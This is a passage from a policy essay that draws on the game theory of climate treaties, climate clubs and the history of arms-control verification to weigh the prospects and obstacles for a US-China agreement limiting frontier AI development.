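Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but the United States never ratified the treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 percent above that level. Barrett recalls in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that Canada later withdrew when it looked unlikely to comply.

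The penalty for missing a target was weak because each country would have had to impose it on itself. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next round. But it also had to agree to its own target for that round, so it could hold out for a generous one or refuse to sign. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel, in which the injured side did the punishing and had a reason to do it. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida oranges, and Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones took effect.

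Kyoto also let countries comply without changing much. Russia's target was its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen 29 percent below that after its economy collapsed, so it had spare permits to sell. A rich country could buy them and meet its target while total emissions stayed the same. After the United States left, Canada and Japan demanded looser accounting rules before they would ratify. As first designed, the treaty would have covered 63 percent of the world's 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth.

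Promises that depended on other countries had done no better. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the proposal. At Kyoto, European governments offered a 15 percent cut in emissions on similar terms and settled for 8 percent.

### Paris and its current standing

Keohane (2016) judged that UN climate diplomacy had so far had little effect on emissions. The Paris Agreement replaced imposed targets with ones that each country announces for itself, and regular reviews are supposed to embarrass countries that do too little. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this method in an experiment in which groups could contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Barrett (2016) reports in *The Paris Agreement* that reviews led people to set higher targets and make bigger pledges, but not to contribute more.

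Harstad (2022) is more favourable to treaties of this kind. When participation is fixed in his model, they produce smaller cuts than treaties that negotiate every country's target together, and everyone is worse off. When countries can decide whether to take part, the result reverses, because a weak treaty with nearly every country in it can do more than a strict one that the largest polluters avoid.

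The Paris Agreement's results are mixed. Before it, projections put warming at more than 4°C. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* puts it at just over 2.5°C if countries carry out their current plans in full. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* gives the UN Environment Programme's figure of 2.8°C under existing policies. Paris doesn't explain all of the improvement, since solar power and batteries became far cheaper over the same years.

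The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026 and sent nobody to that year's UN climate conference in Antalya. The conference ended on November 22 without a joint declaration, the first such failure since 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries had rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. The Paris Agreement remains in force, and Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists decisions on narrower subjects such as carbon markets and money for adaptation.

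AI developers' safety policies work much like Paris pledges, since each company writes its own and nobody punishes a company for changing it. Anthropic removed its pause promise in February 2026 much as Canada withdrew from Kyoto, and each did so when keeping its commitment might have become expensive.

### Barrett's theory, worked through

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between governments, so Barrett (1994) argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it because leaving or cheating would leave that member worse off. Under the usual test, given in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

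In the simplest case, cutting emissions costs a country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. If *c* is larger than *b*, no country cuts alone. If *k* countries sign an agreement and decide together, cutting gives each of them *k* × *b* at a cost of *c*, so they cut only if *k* × *b* is at least *c*. The stable agreement has the smallest *k* that meets this condition.

Suppose a country pays *c* to cut its emissions, and each country's cut gives every country a benefit of *b*. If *c* is 2.5*b*, two signatories would each pay 2.5*b* to get 2*b*, so they would not cut. Three would each get 3*b* and come out 0.5*b* ahead. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5*b*, so all three stay. A fourth country already gets 3*b* for free. If it joined, it would get 4*b* but pay 2.5*b*, leaving 1.5*b*,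 so it stays out. Three countries sign and the rest free-ride. If *c* is 1.5*b*, two countries are enough.

The table shows what happens in a world of ten countries when *b* is 1. The last column compares their total gain with what they would gain if all ten cut.

| Cost of cutting | Countries that sign | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider | Total gain, out of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
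| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 of 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 of 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 of 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | no outsiders | 5 of 5 |

All ten countries sign only when cutting emissions costs nearly as much as the cuts are worth to the whole world, so a full agreement adds little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds the same pattern when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Depending on the problem, cooperation can fail with only three countries or succeed with 200, but 200 will cooperate only when the total gain is small. He also finds that a treaty able to deter countries from leaving can easily deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheating country can do is act as if it had left.

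Real treaties are larger than simple models of free-riding predict. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Some of these treaties probably require little beyond what members would have done anyway. Harstad offers another explanation. If a country stays out, the others may sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest less in clean technology when they expect to renegotiate soon, so a country that stays out also hurts itself.

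### Trade bans and climate clubs

A trade ban can make a much larger agreement stable. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's work, adds a ban on trade between members and non-members to the same game. Suppose again that there are ten countries and that cutting costs 2.5, and that a country loses 0.5 for each country it can no longer trade with. If five others have joined, a country gets 2.5 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. If seven others have joined, it gets 3.5 by staying out and 4.5 by joining. The tipping point is six, and once more countries than that have joined, the rest want to join too. When all ten are members, they trade freely and each gains 7.5. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so the main task is to get enough countries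 to join at the start.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar for the climate in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Members of a climate club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff brings in revenue, so members would want to keep it.

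Nordhaus tested tariffs on non-members in a model with 15 regions. Without tariffs, the agreement always fell apart, even when it started with the Kyoto Protocol's members. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 2 percent tariff brought every region in. At $50, achieving most of the possible gain took a tariff of at least 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff, the highest he tried, did almost nothing, because staying out and paying the tariff was cheaper than joining. Penalties can therefore support moderate limits more easily than severe ones, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop AI development altogether.

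Payments can also enlarge a club. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, find that a club without payments has at most three members. If members pay non-members, it can grow to half of all countries, and if non-members can also make payments, an agreement among all countries is possible.

### What AI could borrow

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the Montreal Protocol in proposing that national moratoria on advanced AI could lead to a treaty and an international consortium. *Agreements Have a Clock* names the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement as precedents for a pause because each relied on terms the parties could check.

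Limiting AI is clearly easier than limiting climate change in one respect, because far fewer countries matter. By 2012 the Kyoto Protocol covered only a fifth of global emissions, whereas Epoch AI's figures suggest that American and Chinese companies own at least three quarters of the world's AI compute. In Barrett's simplest case, if cutting emissions costs a country 1.5 times the benefit its cut brings to each country, two countries will both sign, and neither can free-ride because the other would stop cutting too. If it costs 2.5 times that benefit, an agreement between the two isn't worthwhile. Whether an agreement between only Washington and Beijing could work therefore depends on how much each would give up by slowing down, compared with how much safer each country's restraint would make them both.

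The Montreal Protocol's limit on consumption, which counts imports as well as domestic production, suggests how to write a limit on compute. A treaty would have to count the chips a country's companies rent abroad as well as those in its own data centres, or the companies could train the same models overseas. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 already covers compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, though its purpose is to help the United States win the AI race.

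The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties would be harder to copy for AI, even though customs officers can identify advanced chips as easily as CFCs. The threat of trade restrictions worked because countries that stayed out of the protocol had something to lose. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so threatening to withhold them would give China little new reason to join an agreement.

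The standards body Trager proposes would work like a club, since its members would sell AI technology only to certified countries. Its penalties would be less credible than the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, though, because the lost sales would cost members money. Nordhaus also says a club must be able to exclude outsiders at little cost to its members. Members could withhold chips, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

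Barrett recommends splitting the climate problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, because a single treaty can only be as strong as its least enforceable part. If the US and China took this approach to AI, disagreement over recursive self-improvement would not have to delay an agreement on biological weapons. Similarly, governments at Antalya reached decisions on carbon markets even though they could not agree on fossil fuels.

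A known threshold for disaster can also encourage restraint. If everyone knows how much effort will prevent the disaster, each large country can see that its own contribution may decide the outcome. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* concludes from experiments that people may need to know the threshold to within 10 to 30 percent before they act together. Even groups that received an early warning did not reliably avoid the disaster.

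Nobody knows the danger point for AI nearly that well. MIRI's proposed limit on training runs is a cautious guess about what would be safe. If training keeps getting about three times as efficient each year, even a limit that was exactly right when set would have to be 10 percent lower after five weeks and 30 percent lower after four months, so it would need constant revision. The Montreal Protocol is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since its members adjusted or amended it seven times in its first 11 years.

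### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious difference between climate and AI agreements is how much a country could gain by cheating. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.5 a year in a climate agreement between two countries, so each gains 0.5 a year by keeping it. If one secretly stops cutting emissions, and the other takes a year to notice and then stops too, the cheat gets 1 in the first year instead of 0.5, and nothing afterwards. Its extra gain is cancelled after one more year without the agreement. Now suppose the agreement limits AI instead, and a year of secret work also gives the cheat a lead worth 10. It would take 21 years of lost cooperation to cancel that gain. The deceived country would lose 0.5 in the climate case, but in the AI case it might become unable to defend itself.

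The harms of AI are also much more disputed. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since the late 1950s, but nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to borrowing from older institutions, such as the UN's climate science panel. They include the lack of international consensus on AI's dangers, in contrast with the unified response to Hiroshima, and the large role of private companies.

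*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work, and warns that AI may need new institutions. But consensus may matter less than that suggests. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had published conclusive evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and tightened it as the evidence improved. Governments have far stronger evidence about climate change, but have not agreed to far stronger treaties. Once a danger is plausible, the cost of avoiding it seems to matter at least as much as proof.

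AI also has no good equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a government that gives up superintelligence has no harmless substitute for it. Existing models and narrow systems for medicine or driving could provide some of the benefits, but not the military advantage the government hoped for. The inference-only chips proposed in October 2026 would come closest to the Montreal Protocol's arrangement, because they would give chipmakers a replacement to sell.

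These agreements were also slow to take effect. Governments took 23 years after signing the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs worldwide, and the Kyoto Protocol took 11 years to begin its first round of cuts. Climate treaties could tolerate some delay because the damage builds up over decades, but the AI swarm that Amodei fears could be a year away or less.

### What the United States and China did about the climate

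The United States and China have made joint climate promises several times while competing in almost everything else. In Beijing in November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi announced targets together. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. China had never promised a peak before. American politicians had long attacked Kyoto for asking nothing of China, so the announcement weakened their main argument. The two countries formally joined Paris on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 deal might count as a small coalition of the kind the theory predicts.

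They issued another declaration at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, promising to cooperate during the 2020s, particularly on methane. It provided for a working group, but Beijing suspended climate talks the following August over Taiwan. The Sunnylands statement of November 2023 revived the group just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The two governments also used the statement to back a global tripling of renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to say that their next national targets would cover all greenhouse gases. The UN climate conference in Dubai adopted the tripling goal a few weeks later, and the target China announced in 2025 did cover all greenhouse gases.

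These statements changed diplomacy more than they changed emissions. American emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level. The main regulation meant to deliver Obama's promise was blocked by the Supreme Court before it took effect. China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly a fifth in the decade after 2014, which its promise allowed. China also built wind and solar power faster than any other country, but it had other strong reasons to do so, including dirty air in its cities and an export industry that now dominates the world market for solar panels.

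Climate and ozone agreements show that the two governments can work together on a shared danger while they distrust each other. Cooperating carried little risk because neither would have become militarily weaker if the other had broken its promise. China has stayed in the Paris Agreement through both American withdrawals, partly because its solar, battery and electric car industries profit from climate policy whether or not the United States takes part. A limit on frontier AI would bring China no comparable benefit if the United States left, so China would have much less reason to comply.

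## What arms control teaches

Arms control is harder than climate policy, because a government that keeps its promise while its rival cheats may lose a war. Even so, governments have agreed to limit battleships, missiles, nuclear tests and poison gas, often with enemies they did not trust. They have failed to agree much more often, and some of the reasons apply directly to AI.

### Why arms control is rare

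Two states that arm against each other often end up with about the same balance of power as before, so both would save money by agreeing to that balance in advance. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that the main obstacle to such agreements is monitoring. A state has to be open enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but that openness can also show the rival what to attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

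Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991, but it kept obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed this. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear the inspections. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on his security services. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services a few weeks earlier.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how little room for agreement this can leave. Suppose an arms race is worth 0 to each of two governments and a limit that both keep is worth 4. A government that cheats gets 10 if undetected and 0 if caught, because the race resumes. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *d*) on average, so neither government gains by cheating once *d* reaches 0.6. But inspections also expose secrets. If complete openness would do a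 government harm of *k*, and the harm rises in proportion to *d*, the agreement is worth 4 − 0.6*k* to each side, and neither will sign if *k* is above about 6.7. If undetected cheating is worth 40 instead of 10, *d* has to reach 0.9, and the highest *k* at which they would sign falls to about 4.4.

| Cost of complete openness (*k*) | Value of the agreement if cheating is worth 10 | Value if cheating is worth 40 |
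|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

How much a country risks by allowing inspections depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that civil uses obstruct arms control in two ways. If outsiders cannot easily distinguish the military version of a technology from the civil one, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also part of ordinary industry, they will see many secrets unrelated to weapons. A missile silo is distinctive and has no commercial use, but a fermentation tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of valuable commercial processes.

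Governments often sign arms-control agreements that nobody monitors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. Under others, governments report on themselves or can only raise concerns. Agreements with independent checks became common late in the Cold War and just after it, with 17 made in the 1990s, but none were made in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day workshop, so its categories are rough, but the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would clearly belong in the group without oversight.

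### Ships and missiles that rivals could count

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total weight of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It provided for no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build, and foreign naval attachés could see the shipyards. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building them until a second treaty capped them in 1930. By 1934 many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. Japan gave notice that year that it would leave the treaty, and its obligations ended two years later.

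The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a warning. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants Washington to talk to China about AI but to sign no enforceable limits, because rivals could use them to catch up. The treaty only partly supports this argument. It limited the battleship race for 14 years, when all the main naval powers wanted to save money, and Japan withdrew openly. But it also barred the United States from fortifying most of its islands in the western Pacific, which helped Japan when war came.

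The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each. A country that could shoot down most missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. By limiting defences, the treaty reduced both dangers. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control, disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that Richard Nixon's administration combined several of them in the ABM Treaty. The United States or China could therefore want to gain something from an AI agreement and still be sincere about it.

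A second agreement signed that day froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 on land and the United States about 1,050, which Washington accepted because it had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Both countries added warheads, and the American total roughly doubled during the 1970s. A limit on training compute would have a similar gap, since developers could use more compute to run their models instead.

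In 1983 satellites also revealed a serious violation, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the breach six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait because a single radar could not have protected the Soviet Union from retaliation.

### Agreements that stalled on inspection

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the mines. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first.

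The Baruch and Gromyko plans each asked the other side to take the early risk. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm without knowing what Soviet scientists were doing. Neither government accepted the other's sequence, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If Washington offered to negotiate over AI while holding a lead of 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic recommends, China would be in a position much like the Soviet Union's under Baruch's plan.

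In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections would help because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than the result of a technical calculation.

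Suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year and a country that was cheating needed to hide ten tests among them. Seven random inspections would catch at least one test about 68 percent of the time, and three would do so about 37 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't establish how high the chance of detection needs to be.

American opponents of a ban also warned that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The governments gave up on a complete ban and in August 1963 banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.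 They went on testing underground.

### Treaties that reach into civil industry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, openly treats its members unequally. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons may keep them but promise to pursue disarmament. All the others renounce them, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and get access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. Many countries accepted these unequal terms because their neighbours did too, and because a superpower protected them.

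IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted any to weapons. This worked for the material governments declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. The agency then sought the right to look beyond declared sites. Another weakness is that countries can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

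The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. Daley lists disputes over business secrets, biodefence research and export controls among the causes.

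The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, did much better. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. A company can cover sensitive equipment or papers if it satisfies the inspectors another way. Negotiators tested inspections in real factories before finishing the text. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention also restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their own governments to join. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. However, Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons.

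The chemical and biological weapons conventions suggest that governments can inspect a civil industry if the companies gain from the arrangement and the inspectors know what to look for. Factories have to make some nerve-agent ingredients in large quantities, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a few cells. Training a frontier AI model resembles the chemical case because it takes thousands of chips, but a finished model is more like the biological case once someone can copy its weights. The chemical convention also benefited from the fact that the United States and Russia had nuclear arms and so had little use for chemical weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks of AI that way.

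### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a divide between people who find nuclear analogies useful for AI and people who consider them a distraction. The comparison is more useful when made point by point.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What this means for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable material | Plutonium and enriched uranium, measured by weight | Advanced chips, although copying a model's weights costs almost nothing | Governments can count inputs more easily than finished models |
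| Visibility | Tests, silos and large plants | Large data centres, but not the work they are doing | Inspectors need records as well as satellites |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | It has to work through domestic law |
| Civil value | Mainly electricity, which reactors can make without bomb-grade material | The same models serve hospitals, programmers and armies | Limits cost more, and inspections reveal more |
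| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Terms can go out of date during the talks |
| Value of a small lead | Little, once both sides can retaliate | Possibly great, if AI speeds up its own research | Even modest cheating could be dangerous |

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison for three of these differences: ownership, physical form and speed. They also describe AI advances as coming from small laboratories and computing clusters. That is only partly true of frontier training, which takes more than 100,000 chips, so the physical difference is smaller than they suggest.

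The slow pace of negotiation is a more serious problem. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took nine years to negotiate, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. If training methods kept improving at their recent pace, a fixed limit on compute proposed at the start of such talks would in effect be about 20,000 times looser by the end.

A small lead in warheads mattered little in the later Cold War because the US and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other after any attack. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If one side had hidden another 100, it would have had 6 percent more and still faced devastating retaliation. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, 6 percent more compute would add only about nine days to a country's AI lead while both sides kept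 developing. During a pause, though, a hidden programme would be the only one advancing, so an agreement that slows both countries is less exposed to small-scale cheating than one that stops them.

### New START and China's refusal of nuclear limits

New START took effect in 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 Washington and Moscow extended the treaty for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* quotes Republicans complaining that Biden had given Russia a full extension and got nothing in return. A year after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

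The inspectors knew how to count the warheads on the other side's missiles, but the governments stopped letting them in. An AI agreement could fail for the same reason, even if engineers solved every problem of monitoring chips.

Trump has long wanted China included in nuclear talks, but China has refused. Outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In 2020 a senior Chinese arms-control official said that China would gladly take part if the Americans first reduced their arsenal to its level. Tong Zhao, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment quoted in *MAD problem*, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough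 force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

China has accepted at least one arms limit while behind. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests after only 45 tests of its own, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It had hurried through a last series of tests before signing, and refusing to sign would have isolated it. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so it has never taken effect, but China's signature shows that its leaders will sometimes accept a limit that leaves them with less knowledge than a rival.

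### Do both sides have to be equal?

The columnist Faran Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, claims that past strategic agreements between two countries were made at rough parity, or after one side concluded that it could not win. He finds no case in which unequal states regulated a critical technology in a way that ended the leader's overall advantage or constrained the other state's development. If he is right, the American wish for a lead of up to two years could prevent a deal, unless China gave up the race.

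Nuclear history offers some support for Mahmood's argument. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States spent the 1940s and 1950s trying to lock in its advantage, and the era of treaties began after the gap had closed. But agreements between unequal states are more common than Mahmood suggests.

| Agreement | Who was ahead | What the leader gave up | Why the side behind accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
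| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States, over Japan | Battleships, and new fortifications in much of the Pacific | Japan could not win a building race and felt safe near home |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The United States, with about 28,000 warheads to 4,000 | Tests above ground | The Soviet Union could keep testing underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The five nuclear powers | Little beyond civil technology and a promise to disarm | Neighbours would also stay without the bomb |
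| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union, in this class of missile | 1,846 missiles | The United States gave up only 846 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States and five other powers | Economic sanctions | Iran wanted the sanctions lifted |

None of these cases fully disproves Mahmood's claim. The superpowers were roughly equal overall in 1987, and the 1963 ban left the American lead intact. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran deal had more than two parties, although both clearly constrained the weaker states' development. Japan fits his exception for countries that know they cannot win. Britain fits less well, since it had the strongest navy and accepted equality with the United States largely because it could not afford to stay ahead.

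The cases suggest when a weaker state will sign. Japan signed in 1922, when it faced a race it could not win and three-fifths of the leaders' strength was still enough to defend its waters. The Soviet Union refused in 1946, when it expected to build a bomb within a few years and would have been at the mercy of the Americans without one. China's position in AI partly resembles both. Mahmood puts its domestic production of AI compute at about 4 percent of America's, which looks like Japan's position in 1922. But he also cites estimates that American models are only six to twelve months ahead, and a country that close has good reason to keep competing.

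By his account, American policy hawks expect tighter export controls to convince Beijing to sign soon, before the terms get worse. This kind of pressure worked on Japan, at least for a time. It would work less well if Chinese leaders thought AI could give the winner lasting control over the loser, because second place would then be unsafe on any terms. The people most alarmed about a Chinese lead tend to believe this about AI, so they should expect China to resist the pressure.

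An agreement could also allow unequal amounts of compute. The United States now has a 13-month lead from compute alone, by the Institute for Progress's figures. Allowing China 60 percent as much compute as the United States, the naval ratio Japan accepted, would cut that lead to under two and a half months. Allowing China a quarter as much would cut it to six and a half months. Washington might consider the lower ratio in return for inspections, and China would get far more compute than it has now. The history of arms control doesn't rule out such a bargain, although the Biological Weapons Convention is a strong reason not to sign one without inspections.

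The narrowing gap in models may also affect China's willingness to talk. Seth Center, who led the American delegation in the 2024 Geneva talks, thinks China used them to seek advantage. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says China's leaders have since become more confident, because the country now has several capable models, and a little more open about risk. That confidence could make them readier to accept equal limits. Center also sees a risk that Beijing will let the United States worry about safety while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

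### What arms-control specialists said in 2026

Most specialists who wrote about AI in 2026 wanted governments to talk but doubted that a treaty was near. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association, criticized the Trump administration for not engaging constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired. He proposed that the main nuclear powers formally promise to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their militaries would also report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, submit to independent audits, and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI systems from escalating a conflict. The Shenzhen understanding is a small step towards the promise but includes no reports or audits.

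In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the same magazine in July, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argued that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. A company's decision to release a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They want companies to help shape arms control from the start, while the technology can still change. The chemical industry's role in shaping the Chemical Weapons Convention supports their case, but chemical companies had little commercial interest in nerve gas, while AI companies profit from the models an agreement would limit.

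Daley, the chief AI officer at a Canadian university, who has not been a negotiator, published the most detailed assessment in August. He considers an agreement in which each country would declare any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. This would give each country warning while allowing development to continue. Even this limited agreement makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country close to a lasting advantage would prefer to hide it.

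He thinks the old problems of verification could make one another worse. A government worried about spying restricts what it shows. This leaves its rival with doubts, which the agreement's opponents in the rival country use to demand closer inspections, and these increase the worry about spying. AI could speed this up, since software that detects a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule and weak points from the same records. A government would also have to consider what future software might learn from old data.

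Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal compliance and very little else, and he wants them tested jointly before negotiators become attached to their positions. Scientists began testing methods of monitoring a complete nuclear test ban in 1976, two decades before governments signed one. He thinks AI needs the same work in much shorter cycles. If only very large violations matter, as the statistician Fithian argues, the spiral Daley describes would be weaker, because governments could tolerate considerable doubt about small ones.

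*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects arms control for AI altogether, arguing that AI does not suit an approach based on counting and capping weapons, and that China, being behind, would cheat. The foreword to Michaela Dodge's history of arms control, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), concludes that a century of agreements has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. The Biological Weapons Convention supports that conclusion, but the INF Treaty does not, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and inspectors could check that it had. When the Soviets wanted to keep a permitted missile that looked just like a banned one, inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

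Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and came away thinking that there will be no AI treaty with China if things continue as they are. On a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate must ratify it. He expects a deal only after a disaster, such as a power cut that leaves 93 million people without electricity for a month and kills two million, after which Trump and Xi would negotiate directly. The brothers want enforcement tools ready by then, but Jeremie says the technology to verify that China had stopped does not yet exist.

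Arms-control agreements do not always need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which the Constitution requires for treaties. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers as an executive agreement, by ordinary majorities in both houses. The Senate never approved its successor, SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits, until the United States abandoned them in 1986. The hotline and naval agreements did not need ratification either. A president who wanted to limit AI could therefore start without a treaty, though a later president could drop the limit more easily.

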